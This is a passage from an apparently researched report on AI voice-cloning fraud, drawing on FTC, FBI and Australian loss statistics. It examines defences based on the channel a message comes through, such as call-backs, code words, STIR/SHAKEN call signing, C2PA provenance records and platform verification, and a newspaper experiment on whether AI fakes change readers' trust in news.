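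The FTC links much of the overall growth to a sharp rise in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. Among Americans over 60 who reported a loss in 2024, 5 per cent had lost more than $100,000, and they accounted for 68 per cent of the money lost (FTC, 2025). Their reports often concerned investments, romances, or impostors claiming to be from the FTC, a bank, Microsoft or a sweepstakes company. Callers who claim that a relative is in jail usually ask for far less, such as the $9,000 that Gary Schildhorn nearly paid.

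Reported losses to scams that began with a phone call give a loose upper limit on losses to scams that began with a cloned voice on the phone. Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026) breaks down the losses Americans reported in 2025 by how the scam began: $2.1 billion on social media, $1.1 billion by phone call, $1.1 billion on a website or app, $639 million by text and $569 million by email. The phone total includes scams that began with an ordinary caller as well as those that began with a cloned voice. The limit is loose because not everyone says how a scam began, and because a cloned voice can come in later, as in the Hong Kong fraud, which began with an email.

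These comparisons can show only whether cloning has increased what scammers take. They don't measure the harm to genuine speakers, because nobody files a complaint about genuine calls they ignored.

### Australia's falling losses

Australia has the same cloning software as the United States, but its recent history of fraud is different. Australians made 481,523 scam reports in 2025 and lost A$2.18 billion, according to *Continued action critical to combat fraud*, an announcement from the ACCC, the national competition and consumer regulator. The total combines reports to police, banks, regulators and a charity that helps victims of identity theft. Losses were 7.8 per cent higher than in 2024 but 29.7 per cent below their peak.

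Scam losses seem to have fallen again since then. Scamwatch, the regulator's reporting service, received 45,816 reports in the first three months of 2026, 17.8 per cent fewer than a year earlier, and reported losses fell 17 per cent to A$76.7 million. Only 15 per cent of the reports involved any loss. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down* (2026) adds that scam losses reported to police also fell, to A$187.7 million.

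Cheap voice cloning evidently doesn't increase losses everywhere. Scammers seem to have changed how they reach Australians, who reported 77,365 scam contacts by text message in 2024 but only 29,058 in 2025. Over the same period, losses from scams that began online rose by 21 per cent, according to *Scam losses rise to $2.18bn despite steadier reporting* in the mortgage trade magazine MPA. By contrast, Americans still lose more to text scams than to email scams.

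Public discussion often attributes scam losses as a whole to AI. SBS's *New weapon of choice* (2025) reported that the Australian Banking Association had called AI scammers' "weapon of choice", in a half-year when the number of reports to Scamwatch fell by 24 per cent, though more of them involved losses. The headline of ReverseAU's *AI Voice-Clone Scams Drive $2.18B in Australian Losses for 2025* (2026) attributes the entire national total to cloned voices, but that total covers every kind of scam. Bernama's *Australian Scam Losses Rise 7.8 Pct in 2025* (2026), citing the official report, lists the costliest types as investment, payment redirection, romance, phishing and remote access scams. ReverseAU sells protection against cloned voices, so it has an obvious interest in the larger figure, but academics do something similar. Ashraf calls generative AI the "force-multiplier" behind a surge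 in fraud and cites the FBI's total for 2024, a year in which the FBI did not count AI-related complaints.

### One copied face, many viewers

A telephone scammer has to persuade one person at a time, but an advert with a copied face and voice can reach everyone who recognises the person being imitated. This may be where cloning saves fraudsters the most. Suppose a scammer pays $1,000 to show a fake endorsement to 100,000 people and ten of them send money. The advertising costs $100 per victim, and a clone that cost $9 would add only 90 cents.

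Advertising platforms also help scammers find victims. Scammers who buy adverts can choose an audience by age, interests or shopping habits, just as honest businesses do, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). People who reply to a fake endorsement then show that they are willing to believe it. That gives the scammer something like the list of credulous people that made cheap impersonation so profitable in the game.

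Investment fraud is the main use the FBI describes for copied celebrities. The FBI says fraudulent investment clubs use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities, chief executives and other trusted figures in social media endorsements and on video calls. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received about 1,600 complaints about investment clubs in 2025, with losses of $160 million, an average of about $100,000 per complaint. This is the closest official figure for losses from fake endorsements, though the FBI doesn't say how many of the clubs used a copied person.

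The FTC found that investment scams on social media cost Americans $1.1 billion in 2025, more than half of all losses to scams that began there. Many started with an advert or post offering to teach people how to invest. Others used chat groups full of fake investors who praised the scheme. More than 40 per cent of people who lost money on social media had ordered something from an advert, and some of those adverts led to copies of well-known brands' websites, which borrow credibility without using anyone's voice or face.

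Even when a celebrity's face draws in a victim, something else may persuade them to pay. The FTC describes fake trading platforms that show people profits they haven't made and sometimes let them withdraw a small sum, after which they invest more. The scammer gives up that sum to make the platform appear to have a record of keeping its word, much as Shapiro's honest newcomers take an early loss. This scammer borrows credibility from the celebrity and then fakes the earned kind, so there is no sensible way to divide the victim's loss between borrowed and faked credibility.

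The evidence about particular endorsements is weaker than these totals. The Day After AI's blog post *AI Deepfake Scams Cost Australians AU$2 Billion in 2024* mentions that scammers used copies of Norman Swan, a well-known health journalist, to sell fraudulent health products. This is plausible because buyers can't easily judge a medicine for themselves. But the headline attributes to deepfakes a sum equal to all Australian scam losses that year, so the post is a weak source for how common such adverts are.

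Fake adverts leave public traces, unlike private calls, so the person copied or a viewer can find and report them. MPA reports that Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre referred 2,098 advertisements to Google and more than 7,000 suspected scam links on Facebook to Meta, but those figures cover every kind of scam.

### Has the record missed the clones?

The numbers may be small because victims don't report cloning. Most fraud victims don't report what happened to them. In a study that the FTC cites, only 4.8 per cent of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organization that handles complaints. The FTC estimates that fraud cost older Americans between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion in 2024, and says the range is so wide because nobody knows how many large losses go unreported.

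Adjusting for this makes every total larger without changing cloning's share. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Both that figure and the federation's estimate for all online crime are about seven times the FBI's, so AI's share stays at 4.3 per cent.

Cloning could be much more important than it appears only if its victims are less likely than others to report the crime or to mention AI. Companies might be less likely to report it, because a firm that sent a large sum to a fake executive has a reputation to protect. Older people may be less likely to suspect AI. They mentioned it in 1.6 per cent of their complaints to IC3, compared with 2.4 per cent of other complaints, but they may also encounter fewer scams that use it.

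Total losses from investment fraud exceeded $8 billion, but AI-related losses were only $632 million. The FBI argues from this difference that many victims must not realise how far AI was involved. That doesn't follow, because the same difference would appear if most of the fraud had used no AI.

Victims are also fairly likely to notice when a scammer has cloned the voice of someone they know. A mother who pays a ransom and then finds her daughter safe at work learns that the voice was false, and after years of news stories about cloning, AI is the obvious explanation. Complaints may even overcount these clones. Scammers were phoning grandparents and posing as a distressed grandchild long before they had cloning software, relying on panic and a bad line, and some people fooled by a human actor in 2025 probably blamed AI. Complaints are much more likely to miss synthetic voices that copy nobody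 the victim knows, because someone fooled by a fake bank employee has no real voice to compare with the caller's.

If victims mentioned AI in only one cloning case out of ten, the recorded $42 million would imply about $420 million in cloning losses, or 2 per cent of all losses reported to IC3. Cloning would reach 10 per cent only if victims mentioned AI in one case out of fifty.

The other explanation is that most impersonators don't need to sound like anyone. Text messages were scammers' most common contact method in 2025, among reports to the FTC that included one. The FTC partly attributes a 40 per cent rise in reports of government impostors to texts about unpaid road tolls. These texts used the names of real toll programmes and threatened late fees.

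Bank impersonation works without a familiar voice too. In account takeover, a criminal gets into someone's account, often after posing as the bank's support staff. IC3 received about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025, with losses of $360 million, more than all AI-related losses outside investment fraud ($261 million). Some of the most costly frauds in the FTC's records likewise begin with a false security alert and a request to move money to "protect" it. Quartz (2026) quotes Patty Hsue, an FTC official, as saying that victims "really move all of their funds."

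Phone fraud follows the same pattern. In scams that began with a phone call and in which older Americans reported losing money in 2024, the caller posed as a business in 40 per cent of cases and as a government body in 23 per cent. Customers don't know what their bank's fraud department sounds like, so the caller needs the bank's name, a confident manner and perhaps the bank's number on the screen. The callers in Pinellas County managed with little more than that. Older people often see through such calls. About 74 per cent of their fraud reports mentioned no loss, and the largest group of these concerned phone calls, most often from people posing as the government or well-known businesses.

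The second explanation fits the records better for most of the money lost, because the fastest-growing frauds are mainly ones in which a cloned voice wouldn't help much. Under-recording is most plausible for companies, where a few unreported cases could make the total several times larger.

AI might still be helping the other frauds in ways that have little to do with imitating a particular person. Ashraf cites an experiment in which an AI agent held text conversations with people over a week and then made a request. The agent got 46 per cent to comply, compared with 18 per cent for human operators. It saved labour and seems to have won trust without copying anyone's voice.

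### What complaints can't show about profit

A scam that rarely succeeds can still pay. The average AI-related complaint about government impersonation involved $27,200, enough to cover about 300 attempts at the invented price of $90 each, so an impersonator who fooled one resident in 300 would break even. But scammers don't keep everything their victims lose. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze stolen money in 3,900 cases, and the banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved. Victims had reported those cases quickly enough to make a freeze worth trying, so the share recovered from all fraud is far smaller.

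Cost per believed message also depends on how many people the scammer approached, which complaints don't show because most people who hang up on a scammer never report it. Complaints could, however, include much more about whether a cloned voice was involved. Ashraf proposes that researchers record, for every incident, who the criminals imitated, which channels they used and in what order, and whether AI use is confirmed, likely or only alleged. IC3 currently counts both a call in a daughter's cloned voice and a chatbot selling cryptocurrency as AI-related. It could separate them by asking complainants whose voice they thought they had heard.

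## Can trust move from the voice to the channel?

In the mid-1990s Chinese shoe companies lost control of their brand names, much as Steve Moser lost control of his voice. After a series of accidents with counterfeit or shoddy food, medicines and gas tanks, the government told its quality inspectors to concentrate on dangerous goods. Footwear's share of the inspectors' resources fell from about 12 per cent to 2 per cent after 1995. Counterfeiters moved in, most of them in 1996. In *Brand Management and Strategies Against Counterfeits*, Qian (2012) used 31 brands' records from 1993 to 2004 to study how they responded.

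Shoppers could no longer rely on the label. In national surveys, 70 per cent of people who had bought fake footwear had thought it was genuine. Most of the shoppers Qian interviewed in malls admitted they couldn't recognise a fake, and usually went by the price or the shop.

The brands made better shoes, raising an overall score for materials, workmanship and features by about 15 per cent. They also moved sales from wholesale markets to their own licensed shops, so that customers could judge the shoes by where they bought them. Each extra shop cut sales of fakes, relative to sales of the genuine brand, by about 2 per cent in the following year. One manager thought that counterfeiters had little reason to open shops too, because a shop would make them easy to track down. A fixed address is therefore a signal in Spence's sense, because a counterfeiter would face a good chance of arrest on top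 of the rent that an honest company pays.

The 2 per cent figure is less secure than the finding on quality, because companies chose when to open shops and may have taken other measures at the same time. The shops did not get rid of the fakes, and Qian concludes that the brands' own efforts seem to have worked less well than the inspectors had. Some counterfeiters targeted the new route by posing to retailers as a brand's sales representatives who needed to meet a year-end quota and could offer large discounts. In 2011 an American blogger in Kunming even found a fake Apple Store, copied so thoroughly that the staff believed they worked for Apple.

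Channel-based authentication applies the shoemakers' idea to messages. The listener uses the route a message took to decide whether it is genuine, and ignores how the speaker sounds.

### Calling back and asking for a word

The simplest check is to call the supposed caller on a number that didn't come from the message, as the woman in Wake County did. A spoofer can fake the number shown on an incoming call, but the telephone network routes an outgoing call to the number dialed, so the listener knows that whoever answers controls that number.

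British banks have made this check quicker. Since 2021, customers of many of them have been able to reach their own bank by dialling 159, a short number organised by the industry group Stop Scams UK. In 2023 Monzo, an app-based bank, added a screen that shows customers whether its staff are currently on the phone to them. Using either probably costs a customer less than the $9 check in the worked game.

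A call-back fails if the number comes from the scammer, who may have put it in the message or planted it on a website that turns up in searches. Some scammers have stayed on a landline after the victim hung up, so that the victim's next call went straight back to them. A criminal can also persuade a mobile company to move someone's number to a new SIM card (a SIM swap) and then answer the call-backs himself.

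Many victims never call to check. In May 2026 Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, heard what sounded like her daughter having a panic attack, and then a man who said a drug cartel had kidnapped her. Arshad (2026) describes in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* how the man ordered Del Mastro not to speak and kept her busy for five hours, during which she wired $5,400 to Mexico. She called her daughter, who had been at work all day, only after failing to find her at the supposed place of release. Del Mastro could have checked at any time, so the caller's main task was to stop her. In the worked game a listener weighs the $9 cost of checking against the risk of a fake, but a parent who thinks a kidnapper is listening may fear that checking would get her daughter killed.

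Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor who studies voices and persuasion, recommends that families agree on a secret code word, and the FBI gave the same advice in December 2024. A relative who calls in trouble has to give the word. Unlike a call-back, this works when the relative calls from a stranger's phone, as people in real emergencies often do. But the family has to change the word if anyone gives it to an impersonator, and people forget words they never use. The word would also have been hard to use in Del Mastro's case, because the man cut the voice off after a few seconds and could have refused to put it back on. A refusal ought to make a parent suspicious, though a real kidnapper might also refuse.

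People who haven't agreed on a code word can ask about something they both remember. In July 2024, a caller who sounded like Benedetto Vigna, Ferrari's chief executive, pressed another Ferrari executive for help with a confidential deal. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Such questions work between colleagues or relatives, but a bank and its customers, or a sheriff's office and county residents, have no shared memories to ask about.

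### The voice as a password

While security advisers were teaching families to distrust voices, some institutions were using voices to verify identity. In 2016 HSBC began allowing British customers into telephone banking if they repeated a set phrase, which software compared with a stored voiceprint. The following year a BBC reporter's twin brother got into the reporter's account by imitating him, so the check could be fooled without AI.

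Cloning lets people without a twin fool voice checks too. In 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter at Motherboard, got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a clone of his voice and his date of birth. Nick Evershed of Guardian Australia did much the same with Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, using a clone and his customer number. Lloyds replied that its voice check was optional and safer than traditional questions about a customer's personal details. That comparison is fair, since criminals can buy dates of birth and mothers' maiden names. But a customer whose voice has been cloned can't replace it the way they could replace a stolen password.

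Later that year Sherrod Brown, who then chaired the US Senate's banking committee, asked six large financial companies what they were doing about the problem. In March 2024 OpenAI announced a voice-cloning system that it had decided not to release widely, and urged banks to phase out voice authentication for account access. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference he was terrified that some institutions, which he did not name, apparently still accepted a voiceprint. The usual replacement is approval through the bank's app, which ties the customer to a particular phone.

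### What a signed phone call proves

American regulators have tried to make the displayed number trustworthy, so that people don't have to call back. The method is called STIR/SHAKEN, after two sets of technical standards. The caller's phone company attaches a short coded record to the call, containing the number, the company's digital signature and a grade of A, B or C. The company that delivers the call uses a published key to confirm who signed the record and that nobody altered it on the way.

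The grade depends on what the signing company knows. The table combines the rules with the shares reported in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which come from hundreds of phone companies that use its software.

| Grade | What the signing company vouches for | Share of calls received | Robocalls among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, who has a right to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
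| B | It knows the customer, but not whether they have a right to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It passed on a call that began elsewhere, for instance abroad | 8.0% | 7.8% |

In total, 54.8 per cent of calls arrived signed, but the three grades add up to less than that, and TransNexus doesn't explain the difference. Robocalls, or automated calls, made up 3.2 per cent of all calls, so a call graded A was half as likely as the average call to be a robocall. This comparison is weak evidence about calls like Del Mastro's, which a scammer makes to one person at a time.

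Even an A given honestly verifies only the number, not the person calling. *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025), a draft notice from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telephone regulator, explains that consumers can learn from the system whether someone faked the number but often not who is calling. A swindler who rents a number legitimately can get an A, and so would a kidnapper using the victim's own phone. The FCC proposed that phone companies also verify the caller's name and send it with every A-grade call.

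Adoption is uneven. In 2025 the largest American phone companies signed 85 per cent of the traffic between them, while smaller companies signed 17.5 per cent of theirs, according to Transaction Network Services (TNS, 2026). The smaller companies have been slower to replace old equipment, and a call loses its signature when it crosses a part of the network that doesn't use internet technology. Only 42.7 per cent of calls reached TransNexus' customers with a signature in March 2026, so August's figure was a marked improvement. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, TransNexus suspected some signers of deliberately sending calls through old equipment to hide their involvement.

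Signers also give A grades to calls that don't deserve them. The automated calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary falsely displayed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls on the network, still graded them A, the highest grade. Lingo had relied on its customer's general promise to use only numbers it was entitled to. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) proposes that such a promise should no longer be enough.

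The technical standard leaves each phone company to decide what gives a customer the right to a number, and warns that the company's reputation may depend on how carefully it decides. This resembles Klein and Leffler's argument, which works only if buyers know which seller let them down. Someone who answers a call sees at most a green tick and can't tell which company signed the call. The caller pays the signing company. Numeracle, a firm that verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that phone companies earn money from the volume of traffic and not its integrity. In August 2026 the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71 per cent of those calls, roughly as often as other signers.

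The FCC wants phone companies to investigate the companies that send them traffic, including their owners and any past trouble with regulators, and to cut off those that let illegal calls through. Investigating companies is more practical than investigating every caller, because the FCC's database lists 10,872 phone companies, while Americans have 471 million phone connections. The worst offenders may be few, since ZipDX, a conferencing company that tracks robocalls, found that 25 companies accounted for 80 per cent of the illegal calls it analysed.

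### What a signed recording proves

A recording can carry a provenance record, just as a call can carry a signature. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body that calls its records Content Credentials. Software that follows the standard writes down what it did to a file, such as recording, cropping or generating it with AI, and when. It then signs this record and embeds it in the file. If somebody later alters the file without adding to the record, the signature no longer matches.

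Anyone can check a file by uploading it to a free site. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes a "valid" record, which nobody has tampered with, from a "trusted" one, whose signer is also on C2PA's approved list. An impersonator can sign a file too, so a valid record from an unknown signer shows only that the file hasn't changed since it was signed.

Even a trusted record of a recording's origin doesn't show that the contents are true. A phone that signs its recordings will also sign a recording of a loudspeaker playing a cloned voice, and the record will correctly show that a phone recorded it at a certain time. The system doesn't cover ordinary phone calls, because they arrive as sound with no file to carry a record.

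Records are easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't include the record, and some programs discard it when they save the file. C2PA suggests finding a lost record with a watermark or a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a number calculated from the content, which software can match against a database, as music apps do with songs. People can remove or fake watermarks, and fingerprint matches are only probable.

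According to C2PA (2026), more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live uses of the standard by February 2026. Its formal test opened in June 2025, but by 14 May 2026 only 54 products from 31 companies had passed. More than 120 other companies were interested, and there was a queue to get in.

Social media platforms often fail to pass on provenance records or label AI-generated content. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video carrying a provenance record to eight platforms. All eight stripped the record, and only YouTube added a warning, in the video's description. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran two larger tests of whether platforms label AI images and videos. In the first, in 2025, platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts. In the second, described in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest did best at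 67 per cent, YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first test.

Part of the trouble is that platforms look for different marks. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the press standards body IPTC, found that Pinterest detected OpenAI's version of the C2PA data but missed Google's.

These were easy cases, because Indicator used well-known software and wasn't trying to hide anything. An impersonator can choose a cloning program that adds no record, or remove the record with a screen recording, as the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore points out. Labels on AI content therefore do little against impersonators. Records on genuine recordings could do more, but a platform that strips records from AI content will usually strip them from genuine recordings too.

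### Accounts, badges and likeness detection

Most people reach a public figure or an office through a website or a social media account. A website's address shows who controls it only if someone checks applicants before issuing addresses. Almost anyone can register a .com name that resembles a bank's and get the encryption certificate that many people mistake for proof that a site is honest. The American government gives .gov addresses only to public bodies whose status it has verified. A .gov address therefore helps residents confirm that a site belongs to their sheriff's office, provided they look at it.

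Twitter's blue tick used to work in a similar way. From 2009 the company gave the tick free to accounts whose owners it had identified. In November 2022 it began selling ticks for $8 a month without that check. Somebody bought one for an account in the name of Eli Lilly, the drug company, and announced that insulin was now free, and the real company had to apologise. An impostor pays the same price as the genuine company, so a paid tick can't distinguish them. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, as Twitter is now called, €120 million, partly for misleading users with the paid ticks.

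Attackers can still take over a properly verified account. In January 2024 they used the official X account of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, to announce that it had approved the first funds holding bitcoin directly. The SEC had not yet approved them, but the price of bitcoin jumped. A man with a forged identity card had persuaded a phone shop to give him a SIM card for the number linked to the account, and his associates used the number to take over the account. In July 2020 intruders got into the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and others by phoning Twitter employees and pretending to be from the company's IT department. They posted from the accounts and collected about $118,000 in bitcoin.

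Other tools look for fakes instead of verifying originals. In October 2025 YouTube opened a likeness-detection service to creators who earn money on the site. A creator submits an identity document and a short video of their face. Software then searches other people's uploads for that face, and the creator can ask YouTube to remove a fake. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, compares faces in suspicious adverts with public figures' profile pictures.

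YouTube's service finds videos in which a person's face appears, and YouTube warned creators that these might include genuine clips of themselves. At launch, it looked for faces but not voices. It helps most with fake endorsements that thousands of people see, and it can't check phone calls. People who use it because they worry about copies of their face must also give YouTube a copy.

### Does the attack move to the channel?

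Some trust has already moved to the channel, judging by the FBI's figures for account takeover. The SEC's case also shows that channels are hard to secure because each depends on others. The security of its account depended on a phone number, which in turn depended on whoever was serving customers in the phone shop.

For a speaker with a large audience, stealing a channel may cost an impersonator less per believed message than cloning the voice. Suppose it costs $10,000 to take over an account, and the owner gets it back within an hour. If the account belongs to a broadcaster and 1,000 followers act on the false message, each believed message costs $10, compared with $900 for a clone in the worked game, where listeners had grown wary of a familiar voice. If the account belongs to a retired deputy who keeps in touch with three former neighbours, each believed message costs at least $3,300.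 Moving trust to channels therefore protects people with small audiences fairly well, but concentrates attacks on the few accounts that many people follow.

Those few can defend themselves better than the owner of a voice can. A broadcaster can protect an account with a physical security key, notice a false post within minutes, delete it and change the password, but anyone with a recording of a voice can keep copying it indefinitely. Taking over an account is also riskier for the thief. The man who obtained the SIM card had to go to a shop in person, and he was sent to prison.

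Listeners still have to give the channel more weight than the voice. Arshad reports that the finance worker deceived in Hong Kong at first rightly suspected a phishing message, but the copied voices and faces on a video call persuaded him to put his doubts aside.

### Speakers without a trusted channel

A new speaker can get a phone number, a website and a verified account within days. These prove that she is who she claims to be, but that doesn't help much with an audience that has never heard of her. An account's value comes largely from years of accurate messages, so she has to earn that value over time, as Shapiro's newcomers do, or borrow a channel from a publisher who agrees to vouch for her.

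People without a channel may lose more credibility as others adopt one. In the earlier case, three recordings in ten are fake. Suppose none of the fakes carries a trusted provenance record. If one genuine recording in ten carries a record, a recording without one is still 68 per cent likely to be genuine, compared with 70 per cent for recordings in general. If nine genuine recordings in ten carry one, the figure for those without falls to 19 per cent, before any check with a detector. C2PA already advises people to treat content with missing records cautiously. Provenance records can therefore become hard to do without even if the law doesn't require them.

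Some people have good reasons not to sign their recordings, such as a dissident whose signature would give the police a lead. C2PA's standard lets people leave out some sensitive details and asks software makers to let users choose whether to attach records. According to the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, real products could override those protections, and C2PA acknowledges in its own study of possible harms that its system could help to suppress speech. Phone signatures cause a milder version of the problem, since a call that reaches the United States from abroad normally gets a C, the grade with the most robocalls, even when the caller is honest.

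Anonymous sources usually need somebody else's channel. A newspaper that knows who they are can check their material and publish it under its own name. The hardest recordings to place in any channel are those the speaker never wanted anyone to hear, such as a tape of an official taking a bribe. The official won't sign that tape the way a sheriff's office can sign its announcements.

### Did recordings ever stand on their own?

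The philosopher Regina Rini thinks that unwelcome recordings of this kind help keep everyone else honest. People can rely on what others tell them partly because those who mislead them get a reputation as liars or fools. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) argues that recordings support this arrangement in two ways. The first is "acute correction", in which a recording contradicts what somebody has said. President Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his own office revealed that he had ordered the CIA to interfere with the investigation.

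The second, which Rini considers more important, is "passive regulation". People who know that someone may have recorded an event are more careful about how they describe it. After President Trump dismissed James Comey, the director of the FBI, in 2017, he tweeted that Comey had "better hope" there were no "tapes" of their conversations. Trump later admitted he had none. Rini thinks the threat helped Comey, who knew what had happened to Nixon and so had a strong reason to tell the truth. She limits the claim to public events, because most people don't expect to be recorded at home. She offers no measurements, and only suspects that people lie less than they did before recorders became common.

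Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, accepts that fakes have become easier to make and harder to recognise, but recommends strengthening institutions instead of looking for a digital remedy. In the podcast *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025), he also discusses the long history of faked recordings and what deepfakes did and didn't do in the 2024 elections. Sceptics argue that people have usually believed a recording because a court, an archive or a newsroom had established where it came from, rather than just because it existed, and that these institutions can go on doing so when the sound itself proves nothing.

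Nixon's tape fits the sceptics' account better than it fits Rini's. The White House had made the tape, the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to hand it over, and he could hardly deny that it was his. When investigators found an eighteen-and-a-half-minute gap in another tape, a court appointed experts to examine it. Modern courts rely on the same kind of evidence, as one did when it admitted the recording of Burnley's call.

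Rini's other main example is harder for the sceptics. In 2018 a journalist accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexually harassing her during an interview. He denied it, but she had recorded him on her phone. Fukuda conceded that the voice might sound like his, but said he couldn't tell because he heard his own voice only through his body. The public didn't believe him, and he soon resigned. The recording achieved what her word alone had not, even though no court or archive had looked after it.

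The journalist's recording of Fukuda was convincing in 2018 because hardly anyone could have faked it. His excuse would be much more useful to him now. He could say that she had cloned his voice, and listeners would have to decide whom to believe, as they would if she had recorded nothing. Rini's fear is well founded for recordings like this one, made by an individual with nobody to back her up.

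An institution could take over some of the work by examining the phone, questioning the journalist and publishing the result under its own name. That helps only if the public trusts the institution. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that provenance records have the same limitation, because a certificate means nothing to people who distrust its issuer. The institution also has to be willing to get involved. The journalist first went to her manager at the broadcaster TV Asahi, who decided against reporting the story, so she gave the recording to a weekly magazine, which published it. If the magazine had also refused, today she could still put the recording online herself, but Fukuda could dismiss it by calling it a fake.

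## Is a trusted journalist worth more or less once anyone can copy the voice?

The journalist who recorded Junichi Fukuda needed a magazine to publish the tape. If listeners now trust recordings less, they have to rely more on whoever vouches for a recording, so a newsroom or reporter with a good record should become more valuable. But strangers can also clone that reporter's voice, which should reduce its value. There is some evidence for both effects, though most of it concerns newspapers, not individual journalists.

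### Scarcity and dilution

Filipe Campante, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, reasoned that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable", according to beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*. Shapiro's formula for the reputation premium gives a similar result. In the restaurant guide example, if AI cuts the cost of rewriting press releases from $60,000 to almost nothing, skipping the visits saves the critic $100,000 instead of $40,000. The premium needed to keep the critic honest then rises from $4,000 to $10,000 a year, and the value of the critic's good name in future premiums rises from $40,000 to $100,000.

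That gain depends on whether readers will pay the higher price. It also makes the name more attractive to steal, since a year of successful impersonation would bring in about $110,000 instead of $44,000.

Copying could instead make a trusted journalist worth less. In Grossman and Shapiro's example of counterfeit jeans, fakes lower what buyers will pay for the honest maker's label. Audiences may likewise hesitate to trust a presenter's genuine broadcasts when the presenter's face has appeared in fake adverts.

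A trusted source can become more or less valuable, depending on where the fakes appear. It looks better by comparison when fakes spread elsewhere online, but worse when they carry its own name.

### A quiz for the readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested the scarcity argument with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a Munich newspaper that had about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 people took one of two short, randomly assigned quizzes. One group was asked which pictures in three pairs were AI-generated. The other was asked which countries three pairs of real news pictures came from.

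Readers who took the AI quiz answered 28 per cent of the questions correctly, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four possible answers. Readers who took the other quiz got 88 per cent right.

Readers who took the AI quiz were 0.3 standard deviations more concerned about disinformation, or about 0.2 of a point on a scale from 0 to 6. They had little room to become more worried, since readers averaged about 5.6. Trust fell slightly in everything the researchers asked about, including the Süddeutsche itself, the public broadcasters, the tabloid *Bild*, Instagram, TikTok and X. The overall fall was 0.05 standard deviations in the 2026 slides and 0.1 in the 2025 summary by Campante and colleagues.

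Even so, over the next three days, readers who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages about 2.5 per cent more often than the other group, or roughly one extra visit per reader every nine days. After the fifth day the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The extra visits were mainly to political and economic news, with no increase in sport.

The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, about 2.9 per cent of those who took the AI quiz had cancelled, nearly a third fewer than the 4.1 per cent or so in the comparison group. The gap is fewer than 40 people out of about 3,100 in each group, and the true difference could plausibly be from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Campante and colleagues estimate that keeping these subscribers would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper, or about €1.60 per online subscriber.

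The model explains how people can trust a newspaper less and use it more. Readers want accurate information, so they prefer sources whose reports stray less from the truth. Generative AI makes every source's reports stray further, but a trustworthy outlet can limit this by checking its material.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a newspaper has a noise of 1 and a social media feed has a noise of 3. A reader who relies on each in inverse proportion to its noise gives the newspaper three-quarters of her reliance. If fakes add 2 to both, the figures become 3 and 5, and the newspaper's share falls to 63 per cent, because the better source had more accuracy to lose. If the newspaper's editors keep out three-quarters of the added noise, its figure rises only to 1.5 while the feed's is still 5, and its share rises to 77 per cent. The reader then has good reason to trust the newspaper less than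 before but rely on it more. With these figures, the newspaper's share rises only if it keeps out more than two-thirds of the added noise, so being somewhat better than the feed at keeping out fakes isn't enough.

### What the quiz did not test

In an extension of the model, trustworthy outlets can charge more as fakes spread. In the experiment, however, readers of both quizzes said they would pay about the same amount for news, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a rise in that amount of more than about 1.3 per cent. Readers seem to have become more loyal at the existing price, which is a smaller gain than the scarcity argument implies.

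The gain in visits also came from heavy readers, who averaged 11 visits a day and made about 2 per cent more. Light readers, who averaged about one visit every three days, made no more than before. About 94 per cent of the participants already subscribed, and they rated their trust in the newspaper at 2.9 out of 3. The experiment therefore shows how a newspaper might keep readers who already trust it, but gives little evidence of whether it would win over anyone else.

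In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found that the AI treatment made no difference to concern or trust. The survey was large enough to detect a rise in concern as big as the one in 2025. Average concern was slightly lower than in the first sample, so the public had not become too worried for a quiz to increase their concern. The worry may wear off, although the two samples may also have differed in ways that affected the results.

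The quiz's most important limit for the question of cloned voices is that nobody imitated the Süddeutsche. The quiz reminded readers that pictures in general might be fake, which makes the rest of the internet look worse. It also used still images and measured loyalty to a newspaper, not a person. A fake video of the newspaper's own reporter would test dilution, and readers might respond quite differently.

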